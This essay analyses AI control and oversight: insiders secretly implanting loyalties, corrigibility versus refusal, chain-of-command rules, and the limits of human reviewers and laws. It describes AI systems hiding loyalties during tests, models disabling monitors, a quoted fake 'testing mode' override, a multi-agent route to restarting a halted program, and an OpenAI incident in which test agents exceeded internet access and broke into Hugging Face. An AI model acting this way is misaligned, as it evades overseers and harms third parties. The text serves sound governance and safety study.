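A hidden loyalty is harder to notice. An insider at an AI company could secretly train a system to serve them. The system would work normally for its buyers, perhaps including the armed forces, and pass their tests, but it would act for the insider when the opportunity came. To the buyers, it would then seem to have escaped human control, though the insider would have controlled it throughout. If the system also helped to build later systems, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The UN panel's warning that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests applies here too, since a system that recognises a test can hide its loyalty during it.

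Finally, a small group might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains how that could happen. Companies use their most advanced systems internally first, and their staff may have access that no customer gets. If those systems speed up AI research, the leading company can pull further ahead, and it has a commercial reason to release less. Outsiders might not learn how much power the company had built up until it was too late to respond.

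Exclusive access requires one group to gain a large lead and keep it long enough to use it, which is hard while rivals are close behind. Making systems loyal to a leader requires much less, because developers already work hard to make systems follow instructions. But machines would still have to replace most of the people a ruler needs, and armies and ministries change slowly.

A plotter who handed an army over to AI systems would also run a risk, because this would remove the people who could have checked those systems. If the systems turned out to have goals of their own, the plotter might take power and then lose it to them. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could make takeovers by people and by AI more likely.

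### The check that people provide

When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. People asked to take part in a coup can refuse, stall, leak the plan or warn its targets, and Davidson and colleagues worry about losing this check.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will stop it. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, any of whom can stop it, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Suppose instead that the plot needs 100 copies of one AI model, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model's training has taught it to refuse. The copies will tend to decide alike, so the plot has about a 95 per cent chance of success. Real people are less independent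 than the example assumes, because they watch one another before they commit. But good training could also stop the plot, because if developers made refusal very reliable in one model, every copy would refuse.

Human refusal to obey orders has a mixed record. Chinese soldiers did fire on protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and generals who overthrow an elected government are themselves disobeying orders. Machines that obeyed only the civilian government would make such coups harder, but they would also make it easier for that government to seize powers it does not have. Whether obedience protects a constitution therefore depends on whom the machines obey.

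Current rules bar AI systems from doing some things a human official can do. OpenAI forbids its models to enforce law or morality, for example by blowing the whistle. Instead, the company monitors how its models are used and, after human review, may report imminent threats of serious physical harm or other severe risks to public safety to the police. This is sensible when the wrongdoer is a customer, since a model can easily misread a conversation, but it is less useful when the wrongdoer runs the monitoring.

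### Four answers

A designer could tell a system to obey whoever controls access to it, to follow a ranked list of principals, to obey only legitimate authority, or to refuse certain orders from anyone. The table shows the result of each rule in three imaginary cases.

| | A regulator has a valid legal order to stop the system, but no password | A president orders armed drones to surround parliament before a vote | A thief with a stolen password retrains the system |
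|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the key-holder | Keeps running | Obeys, if the president has the keys | Accepts |
| Obey a ranked list | Keeps running, unless the regulator is on the list | Obeys, unless a higher-ranking rule forbids it | Accepts, if the password carries enough rank |
| Obey legitimate authority | Stops, if it recognises the order as valid | Refuses, if it recognises the order as unlawful | Resists, if it detects the theft |
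| Refuse certain orders from anyone | Depends on which other rule it follows | Refuses, if it recognises a coup | Accepts, and may no longer refuse anything |

**Obeying the key-holder** requires the least of the system, which only has to check that a command is genuine, as a bank machine checks a card and a number. Engineers can test this thoroughly, and the key-holder can correct mistakes without arguing with the machine. The single-goal system that Potham and Harms propose is close to this answer. But the wrong person can hold the key even when nobody has stolen it. A dismissed executive may still have a working password, or the rightful owner may be planning a crime.

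A ranked list settles disputes between the people on it. In OpenAI's chain of command, the application labels each message with its source, but the model must still judge whether two instructions conflict and what the higher one was meant to achieve. When two root rules, which rank highest, conflict, the model should by default do nothing. These rules are meant to be firm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a message at OpenAI's own level claims that the model is in a special testing mode and should ignore all safety policies, but the model should still refuse the forbidden request.

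The weak point of the chain of command is its top level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, criticizes the February 2025 edition for moving the fixed rules inside the chain of command, which let whoever was at the highest level change the rest. The October edition partly answers this by putting the root rules above any message, even one from OpenAI. Changing them now requires a new text and new training, which more people are likely to notice, but OpenAI still controls both. Courts, regulators and legislatures have no rank of their own, so they can affect the model only by making OpenAI act. OpenAI also requires only its publicly deployed models to follow the rules. It notes that models without these limits can be very useful for safety testing, but an insider with access to one would have no rules to get round.

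**Obeying only legitimate authority** would, if it worked, stop both the thief and the president in the table. But the system would have to judge who holds an office, whether an order falls within that office's powers and whether a declared emergency is real. Lawyers disagree about such questions for months, and a machine might have to answer them in seconds using information from one of the parties.

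Sahoo and Shenk work through a case in which a computer network gets this wrong although no part of it breaks a rule. The government has lawfully ordered a dangerous AI program to stop. Five AI agents run the computers, each with a limited job. An emergency has led four offices to loosen the rules: there is a new roster of commanders, for example, and the cyber defence agent may flag suspicious users without asking anyone. The failure then takes three steps:

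1. The planning agent marks the stopped program as critical.
2. The cyber defence agent flags the official who ordered the stop, because that official is not on the emergency roster. The network treats an order from a flagged person as void.
3. The agent responsible for keeping services running sees a critical program with no valid order against it and restarts it.

The official record still shows that the stop is in force. None of the five agents could have caused this alone, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents could restart the program, by this route or another. Similarly, none of the emergency measures is dangerous alone, but 7 of the 16 possible packages are. Each dangerous pair needs approval from two different offices, and neither would see the problem by reviewing its own part. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for an imagined network, so the results show what such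 permissions would allow but not how often real agents would do it. They want networks in which no working agent, alone or with others, decides whether a civilian order is valid, which is the opposite of asking machines to recognise legitimate authority.

**Refusing certain orders from anyone** requires the system to judge the order instead of the person giving it. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules under which an AI system would refuse to help with a coup even if the head of the company or the country told it to. The system would only need to recognise a few clear cases, such as using force to stop a legislature from meeting, and would not have to settle every constitutional dispute. A clever plotter would try to avoid presenting a clear case by dividing the work among copies of the system. One copy could plan a drone exercise, another could draft an emergency decree and a third could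 map the capital's telephone network, and each task would look ordinary. A rule broad enough to catch all three would also block legitimate exercises and disaster planning.

### The case for plain obedience

The case against letting machines judge legitimacy is strong. Corrigibility is meant to let people repair mistakes in a system, and the system's idea of legitimacy may be one of them. Suppose training leaves a model that treats only the orders of a company's founder as legitimate. If the board dismisses the founder and tries to correct the model, the model will treat the board's orders as illegitimate. It then has the same incentive to resist as the agents described by Soares and colleagues, which judge any new goal by their old one.

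Even a system that was good at identifying usurpers would wrongly refuse many orders if usurpers were rare. Suppose it receives 100,000 orders to stop or change, and ten come from people with no right to give them. It recognises 99 per cent of the orders from usurpers but also mistakes 1 per cent of the orders from rightful principals for usurpers' orders. It would refuse about ten orders from usurpers and 1,000 from rightful principals, so roughly 99 of every 100 refusals would be wrong. Some of those wrong refusals could prevent an urgent repair.

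A system that judges legitimacy can also be manipulated. An attacker who cannot steal the keys might persuade it that its rightful owner has lost the right to use them. Somebody also has to define legitimacy, and if a developer does it, a private company decides which governments its machines will recognise. OpenAI gives much the same reason for its chain of command. A human official who refuses an order can be taken to court or replaced, whereas a model's copies may refuse in thousands of places at once.

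Some errors cannot be repaired. If a system wrongly refuses to guard a building, its owner can send people to do it or retrain the system the next day. But if it wrongly helps with a coup, there may be no lawful owner left to retrain it. This is a reason for a system to refuse to act, but a much weaker reason for it to resist correction. A system can decline to surround parliament and still accept being switched off, as a conscientious objector can refuse to fight without trying to escape arrest.

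The distinction answers most of the case for obedience, but it leaves a problem that training cannot solve. If a system refuses a president's order, the president can have engineers retrain it and then give the order again. Hudson's definition permits this because it covers updates to any goal at any time. Hudson suggests that a weaker definition may be enough for some uses, and that designers could let the agent specify which updates to accept. But an agent that chooses its updates is again judging its principal. A plotter could also shut down the systems that a parliament relies on for security. It is safer to prevent any one person from retraining or shutting down such systems alone. The systems would still accept every properly authorised change, and people would decide what counts as proper authority.

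### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, each claimed the final say over how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, could be used. The dispute began in negotiations over a $200 million contract for Claude, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, while the department rejected any limits set by a private contractor. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports that Anthropic argued current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would violate people's rights.

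Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

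The government went well beyond ending a contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that President Trump and Hegseth told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

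Two courts then reached opposite results. In late August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic and had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But the department had also designated Anthropic under a different statute, and Anthropic's challenge to that designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.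 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court probably would.

Each side had a serious claim to be the legitimate principal. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and nobody elected Anthropic. If a company could decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, it would hold public power without public accountability. But the meaning of "any lawful use" depends on who decides what is lawful. Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic* describes the government's position as a right to use the tool in any way it deems lawful. A court may disagree later, but a surveillance programme can run for years before a court hears of it. Anthropic built the model and knows its weaknesses, which is a good reason to listen to its warning about reliability but a weaker reason to let it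 settle a question about civil rights.

Anthropic wanted certain uses off limits to every customer, and the department wanted such decisions left to the lawful authority. The limits were contract terms, so neither court had to rule on a machine that disobeyed a soldier, and neither settled who should have the final say over the model. Lin said in March that the ruling concerned the government's response, not how it wanted to use Claude. The appeals court decided that the department could keep Claude out of its systems, which lets the department reject a supplier and look for another with fewer conditions.

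The case also shows the problem of hidden loyalty from the buyer's side. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. The judges' concerns and Lin's finding can both be sound, because a buyer who has no evidence of sabotage may still be unable to rule it out. A parliament would face the same uncertainty if it wanted to know whether the army's machines were secretly loyal to the president.

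Anthropic warns that the appeals court's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If AI systems replace officials who might have refused an order, the companies that supply those systems will be among those who can still refuse. But governments can pressure a handful of companies far more easily than they can pressure thousands of officials, so refusal by companies is a weak substitute for refusal by officials.

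### What training can supply

Training can teach a system to recognise its designated channels and ignore commands from elsewhere. It can also teach the system to refuse a short list of acts, whoever orders them, to accept shutdown and retraining even while refusing, and to hold any agents it uses to the same limits. OpenAI already tells its models to make sure that agents they delegate to stay within the same limits and respect orders to stop. Engineers can train for and test all of these behaviours, though none is fully reliable yet.

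A person becomes a legitimate principal through an election, a law, a contract or an appointment. Training cannot give anyone that standing, and a court or a board can take it away without any change to the machine. People therefore have to decide who may use the channel, remove access from those who lose office, settle disputes between rival claimants and require more than one person's approval for dangerous changes. The lawful authorities also need a working way to carry out their decisions. In Sahoo and Shenk's example, they keep every legal power but still cannot stop the program.

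Checking for hidden loyalties takes both technical and institutional work. Researchers need methods that can detect whom a system secretly serves, and the people who use those methods must not answer to the person they might find. Davidson and colleagues recommend such audits and want several independent groups to have access to the strongest systems. Stix and colleagues propose limiting which employees may use a company's most advanced internal systems and having a board oversee the use of those systems. They also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could be read to cover a company's internal use of a system, so regulators may already have some of the powers they need.

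These arrangements may have to be agreed early, because they depend on the consent of people who might later prefer to do without them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats takeover by the people who control superintelligent AI as a separate danger from takeover by the AI, and warns that agreements to share power may be possible only beforehand. While several companies and governments still have a chance of leading, each has a reason to accept limits that would protect it if a rival won. Once one of them has sole control of a far stronger system, it has much less reason to agree.

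## What can a human overseer do without an institution behind them?

Even those with an undisputed right to control an AI system seldom watch it themselves. A welfare office, a hospital or an AI company usually gives that job to employees, who review the system's output and can reject it. Many laws treat these overseers as the main safeguard against a faulty system. But overseers rarely choose the system, set their own workload or decide what happens when they object.

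### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the usual name for oversight that amounts to more than a person's presence. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. A soldier who approves every target a computer suggests takes part in the attack, but the computer picks the targets. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues try to turn these conditions into something engineers can use.

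The tracking condition requires a system, including the people who work with it, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different, as the mercury in a thermometer moves with temperature but not humidity. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe hiring software that scores video interviews by the applicants' words, faces and voices. It learned how to score them from interviews with the firm's current staff and from those employees' performance reviews. The employer wants a more diverse workforce, but the software may be tracking how closely applicants resemble the current staff.

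The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to understand its abilities and possible effects, both technically and morally, so that somebody can properly answer for what it does. The hiring software also does badly on this condition, because the employer chooses the pass mark but nobody explains to the employer or the applicants how the software arrived at a score.

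A system could meet both conditions and still have no off switch. It might respond faithfully to its owner's reasons for years, and an engineer might understand it thoroughly without having any authority over it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly address this by requiring that people's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system. Another of their examples is a car that can complete whole trips by itself but needs an alert driver to take over on request. The manufacturer advertises the car's autonomy, and the car doesn't check whether the driver is paying attention. The driver has the authority to take over, but after an hour with nothing to do may be unable to do so in time. The manufacturer or a regulator could do much more about this mismatch than the driver can.

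### Giving an agent its terms in advance

Someone who reviews job applications has at least one clear moment to step in, but an AI agent may take thousands of small steps, none of which looks important by itself. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group leader whose agent answers her mail, arranges her meetings and turns down requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved every message, she might as well write them herself, but if she read only a monthly summary, she might learn too late that the agent had been offending her collaborators.

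They propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent acts. The principal writes a "normative agenda" of rules, limits, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The agent works within this agenda, and afterwards she inspects its logs and justifications and revises the agenda. For example, she might tell the agent never to mention unpublished results, to decline invitations to minor conferences and to check with her before answering a journalist. When she finds that it has declined an invitation to a minor conference run by an old friend, she adds an exception.

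The idea builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, which divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. People are worst at monitoring, because their attention drifts and oddities start to look normal. Baum and colleagues therefore put more weight on the work before and after monitoring. The supervisor still intervenes while the agent is running, but on terms set in the agenda.

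The agenda is also meant to make tracking work over longer periods. A self-driving car may respond correctly to every immediate reason to brake or merge and still ignore the passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Researchers call the immediate reasons proximal and the broader ones distal. A human assistant learns an employer's distal reasons through training and conversation. An AI agent has no equally reliable way to learn them, so its principal has to write them down.

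Baum and colleagues hold the principal to strict moral answerability when something goes wrong. She must explain and justify what the agent did, even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. The failure may lie in the agenda, its translation into instructions, the agent's compliance or the later inspection, and different people may be responsible for each.

Strict answerability works well for the research leader, who chose the agent, wrote its agenda and can shut it down. In a ministry or a large company, a supplier may fix some of the settings, a manager may buy the product and a clerk may read the logs. The reason for holding a principal answerable is that they could have taken precautions, and the clerk had no opportunity to do so. That reason applies to the manager, and perhaps to the supplier. If organisations took strict answerability seriously,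 they would have to place it higher up than the person who receives the output.

### Fifty-four seconds

Suppose a benefits agency uses an algorithm to make 2,000 decisions a day and requires a human to review each one. It employs five reviewers, who each spend six hours a day on the task:

- Time available: 5 × 6 hours = 30 hours = 108,000 seconds
- Time per decision: 108,000 ÷ 2,000 = 54 seconds

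A reviewer has 54 seconds to open the file, read it, form an opinion and record it. If a proper review takes five minutes, the agency needs about 28 reviewers. Its five reviewers can properly review 360 cases a day, or 18 per cent. If 20 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 360 will contain fewer than four of them on average, so even perfect reviewers will let about 16 through.

The agency could have the algorithm flag doubtful cases for review. That helps with mistakes in the cases it flags, but mistakes it makes with high confidence never reach a human. A conscientious reviewer could insist on spending five minutes on every file, but if all the reviewers did this, 1,640 files would be waiting at the end of the first day. Somebody would then have to hire more staff, process fewer claims or tell the reviewers to hurry, and the reviewers can't make that choice.

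Policies often assume that this kind of review works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents, of which 23 are proposed or enacted laws, eight are guidance and ten concern two controversial tools for assessing risk in American criminal justice and child welfare. Among these policies, the European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", which might not cover decisions that a person merely signs. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State allows agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

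Green compares what human oversight policies ask of people with research on how people work with algorithms, and concludes that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions the policies expect. For example, they tend to rely too heavily on the algorithm's advice. The policies also do harm by making it acceptable to use an algorithm that would otherwise look too faulty or controversial. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved the result.

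Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict some things more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do, so removing the algorithm would not obviously improve decisions. Removing the human would leave people subject to rigid rules. Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two steps. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why the decision should involve an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. Then it would have to publish the justification and obtain democratic approval before using the algorithm.

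In the imaginary benefits agency, this procedure would reveal the 54-second figure before the first claimant was affected, and the agency could hardly publish it next to a promise of careful review. But approval comes before use. Afterwards, the caseload may double or the supplier may update the algorithm, and reviewers who notice such changes still need somebody to listen to them. Green is also writing about algorithms that produce one decision at a time, which are easier to oversee than an agent that runs all night.

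### What the overseer needs

Rosenbacke and colleagues start with the person who should say no. That person must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done. If a decision can't be reversed, the person must be able to prevent it. The person must also have something to lose by failing to act.

These conditions show what institutional authority consists of. An overseer needs information to detect a problem, independence from decision-makers to challenge their decisions, power to stop the system, and time to do all three. The overseer also needs a motive, which comes from having something to lose, because the easiest course for a busy official is usually to approve.

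An organisation can supply most of this on purpose. On a Toyota production line, any worker may pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish the worker for it. For AI agents, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than the purpose needs and an expiry date. Even under good oversight rules, an agent has no overseer if nobody knows it exists. Their paper cites a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, though it warns that the survey is rough and was commissioned by a vendor of control tools.

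They also want organisations to test their stop procedures under independent observation, or admit that they have not. Without a test, an overseer trying to stop a system may find that it needs a password only the previous manager knew. The motive also needs care, because people with too much to lose choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

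Three of the four authors build tools for reviewing decisions, so they stand to gain if the diagnosis is accepted. They support it with analogies to safeguards in banking, aviation and other fields, and acknowledge that these older safeguards have sometimes failed. They have not tested experimentally whether organisations that meet the conditions have fewer disasters. Two cases from 2026 do at least show how an organisation can fail to meet the conditions.

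### Four stages of approval at Starbucks Korea

On 18 May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a promotion called "Tank Day" for a large steel tumbler that it calls a tank. The date is the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju uprising, in which the army killed 165 civilians, by official figures. The advertising also used the slogan "Tak on the desk!". *Was the Starbucks Korea 'Tank Day' fiasco caused by AI?* (Breen, 2026) explains that "tak" is the sound of a thump, and that in 1987 the authorities claimed a student who had died under police torture had collapsed when an investigator struck a desk with a "tak".

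The promotion had passed through four stages of approval. Bizhankook's *Approved without even opening the attachment* lists these as the person in charge, the team leader, the head of the division and the chief executive. Seven people took part. An internal inquiry found that some of them had signed without opening the design file and that the company had skipped its usual legal review. An executive of the parent group said, "Not a single objection was raised", according to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2026).

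Any approver could have refused at any stage, and they had time to do so. The company said it skipped the lawyers to save time, but Inside Retail's *One week later the Starbucks Korea boycott is still ongoing* (2026) reports that it had settled the name and the date on 15 April, more than a month before the launch. The failure was in detecting the problem. People who had not opened the file could not see what was wrong with it, and those who had opened it apparently did not make the connection. Breen reports that the team added the slogan later and did not send it up for approval, so even a careful approver might have missed it.

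Adding approvers helps only if they check independently. If seven people each had an even chance of noticing a problem and checked independently, all seven would miss it about once in 128 times. If each assumes somebody else has looked, seven approvers may catch no more problems than one.

These people did have something to lose. Nam (2026) reports in *Starbucks Korea sinks into loss after controversial promotional event* that the head of Starbucks Korea lost the job, five employees lost their duties, and the operator swung to an operating loss in the second quarter. But the danger of a large loss doesn't make people careful if they don't connect it to the routine email in front of them. The condition that Rosenbacke and colleagues set seems insufficient unless the overseer also knows the risk is there.

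The company withdrew the promotion, but that could not undo the insult. To prevent this kind of harm, someone has to stop the promotion before it launches.

Breen suspects that the staff had come to rely too much on AI. The evidence for this is weak. The employees said they had asked an AI system for suggestions, but Malay Mail notes that it was unclear whether they had used any. The company investigated itself, and three of the five marketing team members refused to hand over their phones. The case is much better evidence about approval procedures. An approver who doesn't open the file will miss what is wrong with it whether a person or a machine wrote it, and AI systems can produce many more files to approve.

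### Fifty days at OpenAI

At OpenAI, people did look, and some of them saw signs of trouble weeks before the agents under test broke into Hugging Face. Two accounts, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), show how the knowledge moved through the company:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
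- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents using the message board, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident. Its engineers closed one route that the agents had used and rebuilt the affected service, and then the tests resumed.
- On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, and over the next few days the agents broke in.
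- On 19 July, another alert led to an investigation, and OpenAI began to stop the tests. It made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board, or did not see why it mattered, although another team had observed it more than five weeks earlier. OpenAI had people for every part of the control loop that Chin and colleagues describe, but that team's observation did not reach the leaders, who had power over the tests. A diligent individual could not easily have made up for this, because the observer in May may have had no such power.

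Missing information is a weaker explanation for the decision of 27 June, because the responders had found the message board by then. The staff on call could have stopped the test but decided they didn't need to, 13 days before the agents found the credentials. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but adds that this is hindsight. A large company gets many alerts, and an engineer who halted a major test for each one would soon be unpopular. The engineer would also immediately see the downside of stopping, while the harm from continuing fell first on another company.

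A rule made in advance would relieve the engineer of some of that burden. For example, it could require a test to pause after any unauthorised internet connection until a named person who had read the earlier reports allowed it to restart. Such a rule would sometimes stop harmless tests, but it would also have applied in May, when the first team saw the agents get out.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations should record the time between a warning sign and a proper assessment of it. At OpenAI that interval was a little over seven weeks, and the break-in happened during that time. They avoid deriving a general rate of delay from this one incident.

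### Is safety a property of the model?

If so much depends on the organisation, looking for safety in the model may seem a mistake. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people usually can't tell whether a model is safe without knowing where and how somebody will use it. They give the example of phishing, in which a criminal's email leads the victim to a harmful web page. The email itself may be ordinary, and the model that writes it is never shown the page. A model that refused to write anything a phisher could use would have to refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses.

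Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they apply it less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model never to produce them.

Given the exceptions, one can reasonably reply that safety is sometimes a property of the model, because the model is sometimes the best place to fix a problem. If a model habitually writes code with security holes, its developer can retrain it once and improve every customer's work, which is faster and more reliable than asking every customer to find the holes. Neither position supports a general rule about where to put safeguards, so somebody has to decide case by case.

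Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model lacks information about its surroundings matters for control because it also applies to the question of whom a system should obey. A model may be unable to tell whether an order is lawful, or whether its small task is part of a larger plot, for the same reason that it can't recognise a phishing email.

This applies less well to shutdown, because a model can leave an off switch alone without knowing its user's plans. A tendency to disable monitors is present wherever the model is deployed, and a reviewer with 54 seconds per decision will struggle to compensate for it, so developers have good reason to work on it in training. But this tendency is not wholly a property of the model. In Hudson's experiment, the same models disabled their monitor far less often when the prompt described their goal differently. A developer's finding that a model accepts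 shutdown therefore describes its behavior under particular instructions.

Control over an AI system depends partly on things outside the model, whatever its instructions, such as whether anyone is watching, whether they can reach the off switch and whether they will get into trouble for using it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers are keen to find faults they can fix by retraining but have little reason to look for dangers they can't fix, so outsiders should lead that search. Outsiders should probably also lead the search for gaps in oversight, because a company has little to gain from discovering that nobody there could have stopped its last release.

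### Powers to stop and duties to report

Laws can give overseers some of what their employers do not. Of the four rules below, one gives somebody the means to stop a system, and the others mostly require companies to tell somebody about the system.

| Rule | What it creates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Means for the people overseeing a high-risk system to override its output and stop it | Enacted; applies to most high-risk systems from December 2027 |
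| California's SB 53 | Duties to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, with protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duties to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

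Article 14 covers systems that the EU classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and welfare. Their makers must design them so that overseers can understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, whoever uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As written, these rules come close to what Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. They were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them.

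The power belongs to an employee of the organisation that uses the system, and it covers only that organisation's use. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time per decision, so the benefits agency could install a stop button and still allow its reviewers 54 seconds. The article wouldn't have helped in the two cases from 2026 even if they had happened in Europe, because a coffee promotion is not a high-risk use and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Article 93 gives a stronger power to an outsider, the European Commission, which can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

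The three American laws apply to large developers of the most advanced models. California gives them 15 days to report most incidents, and 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has already opened registration for developers, and its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of these companies, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). An audit makes it more likely that someone outside the company will detect a problem, but a critical audit does not itself shut down a system.

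None of the three creates a specific power to order a model's shutdown. New York came nearest. The bill that its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. (Proposals to slow the development of AI as a whole are a separate matter, since they would bind many companies at once.)

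Duties to report can still lead to a stop. A company that must disclose an incident may act sooner to avoid embarrassment, and a regulator that hears of one can ask the legislature for stronger powers. But the reporting deadlines run from the time the company discovers the incident, so a 72-hour deadline does not shorten the time before discovery. At OpenAI, most of the delay came in that earlier period, when neither the people who had seen the signs nor the people in charge put them together.

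California's whistleblower protections may help individual overseers. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and they bar employers from punishing these employees for telling the authorities about a serious danger. The employees can now challenge a decision at less personal risk, but the company still decides whether to stop the model.

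## Can a society, or humanity, be in control of anything?

When a company fails to stop a dangerous model, people often say that society should step in. This assumes that society can notice a problem, decide what to do and act. A sceptic may call that a category mistake, because a person or a company can make a decision and carry it out, but humanity has no central decision-making body and no agreed goals. If the sceptic is right, nobody needs to worry about losing collective control of AI, because no society or species could ever have had it.

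Chin and colleagues concede much of this. They write that humanity has "no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives", and that nobody designed its control loop. But they think humanity can be more or less in control, and they apply their four conditions for control to individuals, organisations and the whole species.

### From one person to eight billion

The table shows roughly how each condition fares as the number of people grows.

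| Condition | One person | An organisation | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | One mind decides in the end | A board or minister decides, after bargaining | No body can adopt a goal for everyone |
| Sensing, deciding and acting | One person does all three | Different people do each, and information gets lost between them | Scientists, governments and companies each do a part, often with nobody connecting them |
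| Enough capacity to meet disturbances | Limited by attention and skill | Can hire, buy and specialise | Vast, but nobody can direct most of it |
| Parts that work toward similar goals | A person's aims may conflict | Pay, rules and dismissal keep most staff in line | Rival states and companies, with few means of bringing them into line |

Goal-setting weakens most clearly as groups get larger. Chin and colleagues think that humanity's goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another. They compare this to mathematics, which pursues mathematical truth although nobody gave it that goal. An observer infers the goal from what mathematicians do. But if observers can infer humanity's goals the same way, any outcome of AI development will look like what humanity wanted, and humanity will be in control by definition. A claim of collective control therefore needs separate evidence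 of the goal, such as a vote, law or treaty that came before the result. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals are evidence of this kind, though adopting a goal is much easier than reaching it.

Even within a single company, the sensing and acting parts of a control loop can fall to different people. At OpenAI in 2026, the people who first saw the agents misbehaving were not the people who could stop the tests. Across humanity, the people who sense a danger may live in a different country from those who could act on it.

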